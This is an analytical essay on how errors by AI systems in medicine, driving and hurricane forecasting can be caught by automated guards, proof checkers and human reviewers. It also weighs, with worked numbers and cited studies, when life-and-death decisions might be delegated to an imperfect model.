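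A crude guard such as emergency braking also has drawbacks. It can stop the car unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision, and it doesn't protect against hazards from the side. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a middle layer so that emergency braking is needed less often. If the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, a second AI that detects only a possible hazard could change lanes before the emergency brakes engage. The middle layer doesn't need strong assurance, because emergency braking is still available if it fails.

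For drug doses, the guard could be a short program that looks up the maximum in a pharmacists' table. Bellay and colleagues recommend restricting a model's output to a formal language that other software can check, which here would mean fixed fields for the drug, the dose and the unit. The guard would have blocked the 270 mg of lidocaine. If one in 100 of the model's answers contains an overdose and the guard misses one in 10,000 of those, an overdose gets through once in a million answers. Because the guard is a small conventional program, engineers can try to prove that it has no faults.

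Bloomfield and Rushby also argued that language models have no model of the world and are therefore "completely unpredictable". That was a strong claim in 2024 and looks less plausible now, but even a model that errs once in 1,000 answers needs a guard.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Combining an unreliable generator with a reliable checker works best in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel applies fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. AI systems now write Lean proofs of research-level theorems, and a reader who trusts the kernel can accept those proofs without having to trust the AI.

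Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 100. If it makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. The kernel discards the failures, so almost every proof that remains is correct, even though the model is wrong 99 per cent of the time. The overconfidence that Khaitan and colleagues measured would do little harm here, since it would only waste computing time on problems the model cannot solve.

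The same method works for some software. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a verifier that tries to prove a generated program correct and, if the proof fails, can sometimes give the model a counterexample to use when it tries again.

Even a perfect kernel can only check a proof of the theorem as written. If the theorem's assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. An engineer who meant to cover patients "under 50 kg or over 100 kg" but wrote "and" could obtain a valid proof that a pump never gives these patients an overdose. No patient meets both conditions, so the proof would hold however the pump behaved. Somebody who understands pumps and patients therefore has to read the theorem statement.

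### Diagnosis, triage and targets

A proof assistant's kernel can check a proof from its text alone, but the text of a diagnosis is not enough to establish whether a patient has a blood clot in her lung. A scan may show whether she does, but scans take time and are sometimes wrong, and someone has to suspect a clot before ordering one. Generating 500 diagnoses would not help without a way to recognise the right one.

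The right triage decision depends on what would happen if the patient waited, which nobody can observe once a doctor has treated her. Identifying a military target is harder still, because whether a person is a combatant often depends on facts that do not appear in any image, and a strike can destroy the evidence. A program can compare a target's coordinates with a list of hospitals and schools, but it will miss a school newer than the list.

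Some errors can be caught without outside facts, by checking whether a model contradicts itself. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite statements, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. A hospital could likewise ask a model whether a patient can safely wait until tomorrow and, separately, whether she needs treatment today. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the team found that contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the errors that two models' outputs shared, while in the rest both models were wrong without contradicting themselves.

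Better evidence reduces errors more than voting does. Wind and colleagues gave 34 models a clinician's short explanation with each radiology question, and the rate of high-risk errors fell from 12.0 to 2.6 per cent. But the clinicians knew the answers when they wrote the explanations. The rate fell only to 9.6 per cent when the models instead received passages that a program had retrieved from a radiology website.

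A hospital could still guard a triage model with a simple rule, such as sending every patient with chest pain to the emergency department. The rule would catch every heart attack that causes chest pain. It would also refer all 100 of the harmless cases in the Swedish survey, where the nurse referred 66. It would not help a patient whose heart attack causes only nausea and a sore jaw, because it doesn't cover those symptoms.

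## Do human reviewers catch the model's errors?

When no program can check a model's output, hospitals usually ask a doctor or nurse to do it. This reviewer can make two kinds of mistake, approving a wrong output or replacing a right one. If the model errs in a share e of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share c of those errors but wrongly overrides a share o of the correct outputs, the error rate after review is

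e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

Suppose a model errs in 2 per cent of cases, and its reviewer corrects 60 per cent of the errors but overrides 1 per cent of the correct outputs. In 10,000 cases the model makes 200 errors. The reviewer corrects 120 of them and leaves 80, but she also wrongly overrides 98 of the 9,800 correct outputs. The final total is 178 errors, or 1.8 per cent, which is only slightly better than no review. If the model erred in fewer than 1.6 per cent of cases, the same reviewer would add more errors than she removed.

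The model's mistakes and the reviewer's may not be equally harmful. A reviewer who stops a tenfold overdose but needlessly lowers a few correct doses has probably helped her patients, even if the total number of errors does not fall. A hospital should therefore count dangerous errors separately.

### Dermatologists as reviewers

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to put numbers into the formula. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing those from CORA, a system that runs on the open model Llama-4 Scout and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

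The published counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5 per cent of the time. It was wrong in 92 cases, and the physicians' final answer was right in 31 of those, a catch rate of 34 per cent. In the 644 cases where CORA was right, the physicians' final answer was wrong in 67, an override rate of 10 per cent. CORA made the physicians more accurate, but their final answers were still less accurate than CORA's own. They could have done much better, because either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right in 94 per cent of cases, but they had difficulty knowing when to accept CORA's answer.

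Citations made CORA's errors harder to catch. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. When physicians judged that none of CORA's citations supported its answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, but when they judged that at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's. Even so, a reviewer can't treat a relevant-looking citation as proof that the answer is right.

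### Wrong advice in randomised trials

Researchers measure automation bias by giving people some wrong advice from a machine and seeing whether they follow it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

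Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The flawed advice had errors in three of the six cases. If those errors did no harm in the other three, they must have lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. The loss was probably larger among physicians who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent consulted it. Every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the results don't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The physicians' 20 hours of training did not fully protect them from the errors.

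Experience helps more, at least with images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
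|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the model's suggestion was wrong. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), experts were as vulnerable as trainees when the suggestion wrongly downgraded a finding, the more dangerous error because it can leave a cancer untreated. Explanations may not help much either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a randomised study in which biased predictions cut clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 per cent. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

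A warning tied to the particular case seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other. But the researchers had inserted the errors deliberately, and other models may spot such errors more easily than errors they tend to make themselves.

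Doctors may agree with a model's wrong suggestion for reasons other than automation bias. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8 per cent of cases, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who could not see it. The difference was not statistically significant. Doctors and models evidently make some of the same mistakes, so a doctor may miss a model's error even if she ignores its advice.

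### When people and models do better together

The same Spanish doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the AI and 62.3 per cent without it. AI often improves doctors' results in this way, but doctors improve the AI's results less often. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) asked 70 American physicians to work through diagnostic cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with theirs and commented on the differences. Physicians scored 75 per cent with ordinary reference works, 82 per cent when they consulted the AI after forming their own view, and 85 per cent when they consulted it first. The AI alone scored 87 per cent (90 in the paper's abstract), not significantly different from the score of either group that used it. *AI Consilium* (2026) finds that, across this trial and two earlier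 ones, physicians with a GPT model did not reliably beat the model alone.

These trials may underrate reviewers, because the physicians and the model read the same written case. In a clinic, a doctor can examine the patient, and pathologists can look at the slide themselves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, but pathologists did harm by adopting a wrong prediction in only 12. Human review also works well for medical notes from speech recognition. It cut clinically significant errors in them from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care. People found it harder to notice what a note had left out.

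The radiology review describes a breast screening programme that used AI in routine practice. Two radiologists first read each mammogram as usual. If neither saw a reason to recall the woman but the AI flagged the image, an arbitrator made the final decision. This extra step found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women screened, with very few extra recalls. The two radiologists had already finished reading, so the AI could not lead them to dismiss a finding.

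A combination can be more accurate than either of its members only if they make different errors and someone can tell which of them is right. The screening programme met the first condition by keeping the readings separate and the second by using an arbitrator. CORA's physicians often made different errors from the model, but when the two disagreed, the physicians often chose the wrong answer.

### Rare errors

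Errors are rarer in a better model's output, and people are bad at finding rare things. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one study they missed more than half when targets made up 10 per cent of the items, and pooling more people's judgements did not help. Errors would be even rarer in the output of a model that is wrong 2 per cent of the time. False alarms also became less common as targets became rarer, so the reviewer of a very good model may wrongly change fewer correct outputs. In the extreme case, the reviewer approves everything and review leaves the error rate unchanged.

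Attention also seems to fade quickly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested people supervising AI agents whose work contained defects but showed no visible sign of failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects immediately after a task that had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but participants often remained highly confident after missing a defect, so a hospital can't rely on reviewers to report that their attention has slipped.

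A second reviewer helps less if she relies on the first. Cymek (2024) tested for this reliance with simulated mammograms in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. When the second inspector could see the first one's marks, she spent significantly less time searching. When she could not, neither inspector reduced their effort. In both experiments, pairs still found more targets than people working alone. Anyone who reviews a model's answer is in the same position as the inspector who could see the marks.

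Paying reviewers to stay alert becomes expensive as models improve. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful check takes $1 of effort and the reviewer earns a bonus for each error she catches. If the model errs in 2 per cent of cases and careful checking catches every error, the bonus must be at least $50 to make the effort worthwhile. If it errs in one case in 1,000, the bonus must be at least $1,000. Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation might prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. For life-and-death decisions, that would be a strange choice if the more reliable model makes fewer errors alone than the less reliable one does with a reviewer.

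### False alarms and time pressure

Some AI systems check the doctor instead, by raising an alert when they detect something dangerous. If the danger is rare, most alerts will be false. For example, if 20 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding, a program that detects 90 per cent of bleeds and correctly clears 90 per cent of the other scans will raise 18 true alerts and 98 false ones.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used a commercial program of this kind. Only 18.5 per cent thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 30.8 per cent said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. Only two of the 65 trusted the program when it conflicted with their first impression. If radiologists have learned to dismiss alerts, even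 correct ones do little good. The survey measured opinions, though, and radiologists may follow alerts more often than they admit.

Review also takes time that many clinics don't have. In one simulation that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, which adds up to an hour and a half a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. The easiest way to save time is to read less carefully. An editorial on the study of biased predictions warned that time pressure would probably make automation bias worse.

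### The cost of disagreeing with the AI

A reviewer may also hesitate to overrule a model because she fears a lawsuit. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI:

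| Version of the case | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Telling participants how often the AI's negative results are wrong reduced the share from a half to a third when the AI had also missed the bleed. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks radiologists are penalized for disagreeing with AI because people assume that it "gets everything perfect". The same expectation makes a machine's ordinary errors look like malfunctions. He says jurors who learn that the AI makes errors have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it.

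The radiologist's workflow also affects how people judge liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 participants. Nearly 75 per cent found against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result.

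Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked American and German adults and German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. When the doctor had given a non-standard dose, Americans rated the reasonableness of the decision 5.16 out of 7 if the AI had recommended that dose and 4.74 if it had recommended the standard dose. German physicians also rated the decision higher if the AI had recommended it, but the German public's ratings did not clearly differ.

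All these people read short hypothetical cases, whereas a real trial would include witnesses and expert evidence. But radiologists plausibly have an incentive to accept the AI's alarms, since rejecting a true one may land them in court and accepting a false one usually leads to some extra tests. In a survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 32.3 per cent of radiologists said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI. Grayson Baird, who worked on both jury experiments, points out that the extra tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort.

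### Making review work

Reviewers need evidence that does not come from the model. Hospital software could hide the model's answer until the doctor has recorded her own, although this would lose some of the time saved. The software also has to hide her answer from the model, because Everett and colleagues found signs that physicians' answers influenced GPT-4's "independent" analysis when it received them with the case, despite instructions to analyse the case first. For AI-drafted notes, a reviewer could list the important facts of the consultation before reading the draft. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that a language model working this way caught 36.9 per cent of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of complete notes. Whether people would gain as much is untested.

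Reviewers also need enough time, which a hospital can provide by giving them fewer cases. Suppose half of the 200 errors in the opening example fall in 1,000 cases that the hospital can identify in advance, perhaps because the model's confidence is low. A reviewer who checks only those cases, with the same catch and override rates, corrects 60 errors and wrongly changes 9 correct outputs. That leaves 149 errors in the 10,000 cases, fewer than the 178 that remain when she checks everything. She also reviews a tenth as many cases, and 10 per cent of them contain errors, so she should find it easier to stay alert.

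A hospital reviewer must have the authority to reject the model's output, and the hospital should support her when a reasonable refusal turns out to be wrong. An operator who has seconds to approve a military target may have the formal authority to refuse but not the time or evidence to use it.

A hospital has to measure how many of the model's errors its reviewers catch, because their confidence is a poor guide. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find agents' errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans, which keeps screeners alert by making targets less rare. A hospital could likewise plant wrong doses among a model's outputs, provided the software removed them before they reached a patient. With about 92 planted errors,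 it could estimate a catch rate of 60 per cent to within 10 percentage points. A model that errs 2 per cent of the time would take about 4,600 cases to produce that many errors naturally, and someone would have to recheck every case to find the errors the reviewer had missed.

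## When may a life-and-death decision be delegated to a model that errs?

If human review adds little, a hospital might drop it and delegate the decision to the model, whose output would then take effect without anyone deciding the case afresh. The simplest argument for delegation is that the hospital should delegate if the model's errors would do less harm than those of the people who now do the work, even though it knows the model will sometimes be wrong.

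### Comparing expected harm

To calculate expected harm, multiply the probability of each kind of error by its severity and add up the results. Telephone triage has two kinds of error, missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals, so the expected harm is

H = E · (1 − sensitivity) · M + N · (1 − specificity) · R

where E callers have an emergency and N do not, M is the harm from missing one emergency, and R is the harm from one unnecessary referral. Under the simple rule, the hospital delegates if H is lower for the model than for the nurse.

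Suppose 500 of 10,000 callers have an emergency. The nurse in the Swedish survey catches 84 per cent of emergencies, so she would miss 80. A hypothetical model that catches 90 per cent would miss 50. If the hospital rejects the model because it is imperfect, it will miss 30 more emergencies than it would have missed with the model.

Unnecessary referrals can reverse this result. The nurse refers 66 per cent of harmless cases, or 6,270 callers. If the model referred 70 per cent, it would refer another 380. It would then do less harm than the nurse only if missing an emergency were more than about 13 times as bad as an unnecessary referral (380 extra referrals divided by 30 fewer missed emergencies). Most people would probably put the ratio much higher, unless the extra patients filled the emergency department and delayed everyone's treatment.

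The choice of human baseline also matters. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, physicians assessed recordings of 1,294 calls to two Danish out-of-hours services in 2016. Nurses using decision-support software seriously underestimated the urgency of 3.7 per cent of their calls, and general practitioners 7.3 per cent of theirs. A model that seriously underestimated the urgency of 5 per cent of the same calls would be safer than the general practitioners but less safe than the nurses.

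Engineers call the comparative standard for driverless cars a "positive risk balance". *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) links it to a German ethics commission's 2017 recommendations. UN and EU rules for automated driving also use human performance as the baseline, but *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) notes that only the EU rules tie the comparison to the conditions a system is designed for. A car that drives only on dry city streets should have to be safer than people driving on the same streets in dry conditions.

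### The case for imperfect driverless cars

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a way to estimate what waiting for better cars would cost. Users supply the assumptions, such as how quickly people adopt driverless cars, how safe the cars are at first and how fast they improve. The model then calculates annual road deaths with and without them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios for the United States:

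| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Years to reach 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios for introducing autonomous vehicles. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the short term in most. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the long-term result held even when the stricter policy required cars to be only 75 per cent safer than human drivers.

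Very little of the benefit comes from cars that are 10 per cent safer. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If such cars covered a tenth of all miles, they would prevent about 370 deaths a year, whereas cars that were 90 per cent safer and covered 80 per cent of miles would prevent about 26,600. Early introduction saves lives mainly because adoption starts sooner and the cars improve as they are driven more. In the early scenario, they are 90 per cent safer by 2035. The argument depends on whether cars need wide public use to improve. If developers could make them nearly perfect by 2030 using simulations and small supervised fleets, far fewer people would die because of the wait.

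Waymo's record supports both sides. Its injury-crash rate is 82 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and it achieved this with a fleet it owns and can recall, without selling millions of people a car barely better than the average driver. But at the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, 37,000 deaths correspond to about 3.4 trillion miles. All of Waymo's driverless miles so far are less than 0.01 per cent of that, so almost nobody has benefited yet.

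A 10 per cent improvement would also be nearly impossible to verify before release. A fleet that was 10 per cent safer would have to drive roughly 30 billion miles, over a hundred times Waymo's total, to have an even chance of showing the improvement from deaths alone. RAND quotes Kalra as acknowledging that there was no agreed way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

She also warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any delay would. She thought the right moment was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. (Her husband co-founded a driverless vehicle company. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work.) A backlash depends partly on what people expect. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association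 of American road safety officials, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

Another reply is that the cars may replace public transport as well as human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that public transport is much safer than driving. A robotaxi that is safer than the average driver could still increase deaths if most of its passengers would otherwise have taken the train. They also argue that a lower overall risk is not enough to make a vehicle acceptable, and most of their reasons also apply to medicine.

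### Severe errors and simultaneous errors

A model can miss fewer emergencies than a nurse and still cause more deaths. Suppose the nurse misses 80 emergencies, mostly mild ones, and 10 per cent of those callers die as a result, while the model misses 50 and 20 per cent die. The nurse's errors then cause 8 deaths and the model's cause 10. The formula gives the wrong answer here because it uses the same M for every missed emergency. A hospital can correct this by estimating the harm separately for each type of emergency, such as heart attacks and strokes, provided its tests include enough cases of each.

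Some errors can also be corrected in time. If a nurse called back everyone who had been told to stay at home and rescued half of those with a missed emergency, the model's uncorrected misses would fall from 50 to 25 and the nurse's from 80 to 40. The model would still have fewer, and if the hospital had overestimated it, less harm would be done before the hospital found out. An irreversible decision, such as withdrawing life support, can't be corrected this way, so delegating it requires stronger evidence.

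Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that braked hard but hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. After stopping, it lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath. Crash statistics record this as one crash and do not show that the worst part was avoidable. American regulators can order a recall over a dangerous pattern of behaviour, and historically they have not weighed that pattern against the vehicle's overall record. This is sensible, because one fault can be corrected without giving up the benefits of the whole fleet.

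The formula also treats each error as equally harmful, no matter how many occur at once. One stalled robotaxi is a nuisance, but Koopman and Widen report several mass strandings, one apparently caused by a concert that overloaded the mobile phone network. They ask what would happen in an earthquake. Hundreds of stalled cars could block ambulances, so the harm would grow faster than the number of stalled cars.

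A triage model could fail everywhere at once after a faulty update. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that an update makes it miss half of all emergencies. Its expected number of misses is then 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 250, or 60, still fewer than the nurse's 80. Each caller remains safer with the model, so the possibility of a terrible year is a weak reason to reject it outright, though it does justify trying every update on a small share of calls first.

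### Harm to different people

Suppose that 100 of the 500 emergencies involve callers who speak little of the local language, and that the model processes their speech poorly. The nurse misses 16 per cent of emergencies among these callers and the same share among the rest.

| Missed emergencies | Nurse | Model | Nurse for callers with little of the language, model for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
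| Callers with little of the language (100) | 16 | 30 | 16 |
| Other callers (400) | 64 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 50 | 36 |

Under the simple rule, the hospital would give every call to the model, although this nearly doubles the risk for one group. Dividing the calls by group is fairer and saves more people, but the hospital can do this only if it has tested the model on each group and can tell the callers apart. Otherwise, it has to decide whether 44 fewer missed emergencies in one group can justify 14 more in the other. The simple rule's most serious weakness is that it permits any such exchange that lowers the total.

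In San Francisco, 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents the fire department reported were around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. Koopman and Widen find this concerning, but note that the district is also one of the busiest in the country for emergency services, which probably explains some of the concentration. Waymo's figures show no sign that its driverless cars protect passengers at the expense of people outside them. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93 per cent less frequent than the human benchmark, those involving cyclists 86 per cent and those involving motorcyclists 82 per cent. Injury crashes overall were less frequent in every city, but the reduction varied from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco.

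### Uncertain rates and fading skills

The hypothetical model's 90 per cent sensitivity would have to come from a test. If the test included 50 emergencies and the model caught 45, its true sensitivity could be from about 78 to 97 per cent, so it might be worse than the nurse. If it caught 450 out of 500, the range would narrow to between 87 and 92 per cent, above the nurse's 84. The hospital could collect 500 emergencies by running the model silently alongside the nurse for 10,000 calls. If the model really is better, the nurse would miss 30 more emergencies during the trial than the model would have, which is acceptable to avoid a permanent mistake.

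Published accuracy figures are no substitute for such a trial. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* cites a 2025 review in which accuracy ranged from 11.5 to 90 per cent for symptom-checking apps and from 57.8 to 76 per cent for language models, most of which are now outdated.

Outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for most driverless cars, because only Waymo publishes its mileage. Even a well-measured rate applies only where the cars have driven. The independent study of Waymo covered no motorways, where people have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A city satisfied with the results on its streets would need new evidence before allowing the cars onto its motorways.

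Delegation can also weaken nurses' triage skills through lack of practice, and the model may one day fail or have to be withdrawn. If the nurses' sensitivity had by then fallen from 84 to 70 per cent, they would miss 150 of the 500 emergencies instead of 80. There is little direct evidence on how fast triage skills fade. In interviews cited by *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, Swedish nurses who moved to text-based triage said they had lost the "clinical ear", the ability to hear urgency in a caller's voice or breathing. They lost information more than skill, but nurses who never hear callers get no practice at listening to them.

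A hospital could keep its nurses in practice by giving them a random tenth of the calls. They would miss 8 of the 50 emergencies in that tenth, while the model would have missed 5, so the precaution would result in three more missed emergencies per 10,000 calls. It would also give the hospital an up-to-date measurement of how well people do the job.

### Who answers for the decision?

When a nurse misses a caller's heart attack, the family can ask her what she heard and why she told the caller to stay at home. A model can also give an explanation, but it may not describe what led to the model's advice, and nobody can hold a model to account.

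People can still provide much of what the family needs. The hospital can explain why it adopted the model and what error rate it expected, the developer can investigate the fault, and the law can specify in advance who pays. But the family cannot get an explanation from a person who assessed this caller and got it wrong. That is a real loss, but it is hard to see why it should outweigh 30 missed emergencies.

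Hospitals should not try to solve the problem by naming a nurse as supervisor of thousands of automated decisions. If she has no time to examine them, she will take the blame for decisions she did not really make.

A good average should not excuse a choice that someone made knowingly. Koopman and Widen list negligence among the things that a comparison of overall risk leaves out. One of their examples is a driving system whose makers programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, in violation of traffic law. A human driver could not defend herself in court by pointing out that she was otherwise safer than average.

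### Are some decisions owed to a person?

Some people believe that a human being must make certain life-and-death decisions, however accurate machines become. They draw on Kant's view that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. They argue that someone whose life is at stake has a claim to be treated as an individual, which requires another person to attend to her case, understand what her death would mean and be open to what she has to say. A model gives the output that is likely for cases like hers, so nobody has considered her even if the output is correct.

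The callers whom the model would have saved have a claim too. Before anyone picks up the phone, a caller with an emergency has a 16 per cent chance that the nurse will miss it and a 10 per cent chance that the model will. She has good reason to choose the model, and if the hospital keeps the nurse out of respect for callers, it is imposing a risk that most of them would probably refuse. (This reply does not work for the callers with little of the language, whose risk rises from 16 to 30 per cent.)

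Someone who thinks a human should decide could answer that rights exist to protect people from decisions justified only by a lower error rate. Few people would accept a court that used a statistical model to convict defendants without a hearing, even if it convicted fewer innocent people.

But a triage nurse only has to establish a fact, whether the caller has an emergency, and the caller mainly wants her to be right. A court also has to decide what somebody deserves, and doctors with one free intensive-care bed and two patients have to decide whose need comes first. People disagree about what would make those decisions right, so there is no agreed answer to measure an error rate against. The argument for a human decision is therefore strong in the court and the intensive-care unit and weak in telephone triage, where callers can also ask for a nurse if they want one. Military targets have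 no such option. In intensive care, a model could still estimate each patient's chance of survival, and the doctors could then choose between the patients.

### Hurricane forecasting

The US National Hurricane Center uses an AI model that often predicts a storm's path better than the center's forecasters do, but it has not delegated the forecast to the model. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes the model, which learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. It starts from current conditions and generates up to 1,000 scenarios for each storm. Random noise at every step represents chance variation in the weather, and differences between separately trained versions represent gaps in what the model has learned.

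Forecasters can see dangers in a range of scenarios that they would miss in a single best guess. Suppose a storm has a 0.5 per cent chance of suddenly becoming far stronger. In 2025 the system produced 50 scenarios at a time, and the chance that none of them would include this event is 78 per cent. With 1,000 scenarios, that chance is below 1 per cent. Officials can then weigh the probability of the event against the harm of acting. If evacuating a town does a twentieth of the harm that a direct hit would do to people who stayed, they should evacuate whenever the chance of a direct hit exceeds 5 per cent, even if the most likely path misses the town.

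The forecasts are also unusually easy to check. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain that the centre issues a forecast every six hours and, after the season, measures how far each predicted position was from the storm's actual one. It then calculates

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The skill of a storm-track forecast is the percentage by which its error is smaller than that of a simple model that does not use the current state of the atmosphere. If the simple model misses by 200 miles and the forecast misses by 56, the skill is 72 per cent, which is what the official Atlantic forecasts achieved two days ahead in 2025. The storm's actual path shows whether the forecast was right because a warning does not change that path, whereas a triage decision can change what happens to the patient.

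By this measure, Cangialosi and colleagues found Google DeepMind's model slightly better than the official Atlantic forecasts up to three days ahead. By early September 2026, its five-day track errors were as much as 30 per cent lower than the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). A month later, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

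For storm tracks, the official forecast no longer seems to be more skilful than every individual model, contrary to what Hogsett says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. His better argument for keeping experts is that learned and physics-based models make different kinds of error, so forecasters learn something from comparing them. A thousand scenarios from one model don't allow this comparison, because they share its faults. The European AI model was very good at predicting tracks in 2025 but so bad at predicting strength that a simple average of past storms would have done better. An official who looked only at its track score would have trusted it far too much.

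Forecasters also smooth out sudden changes. Google DeepMind's model had the lowest overall track error for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, but its predictions swung back and forth. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The centre knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because people find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps changing. This is reasonable, but a program could probably do much of the smoothing by averaging successive runs.

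Two other reasons for human control seem more likely to last. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, points out in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that an algorithm does not analyse live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure. Also, issuing a warning means asking people to leave their homes, so somebody has to weigh that hardship and answer for it. Forecasters have hours to do this, but a driverless car has to react in a fraction of a second, so a person can decide whether to put it on the road but not how it should brake.

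### Questions to answer before delegating

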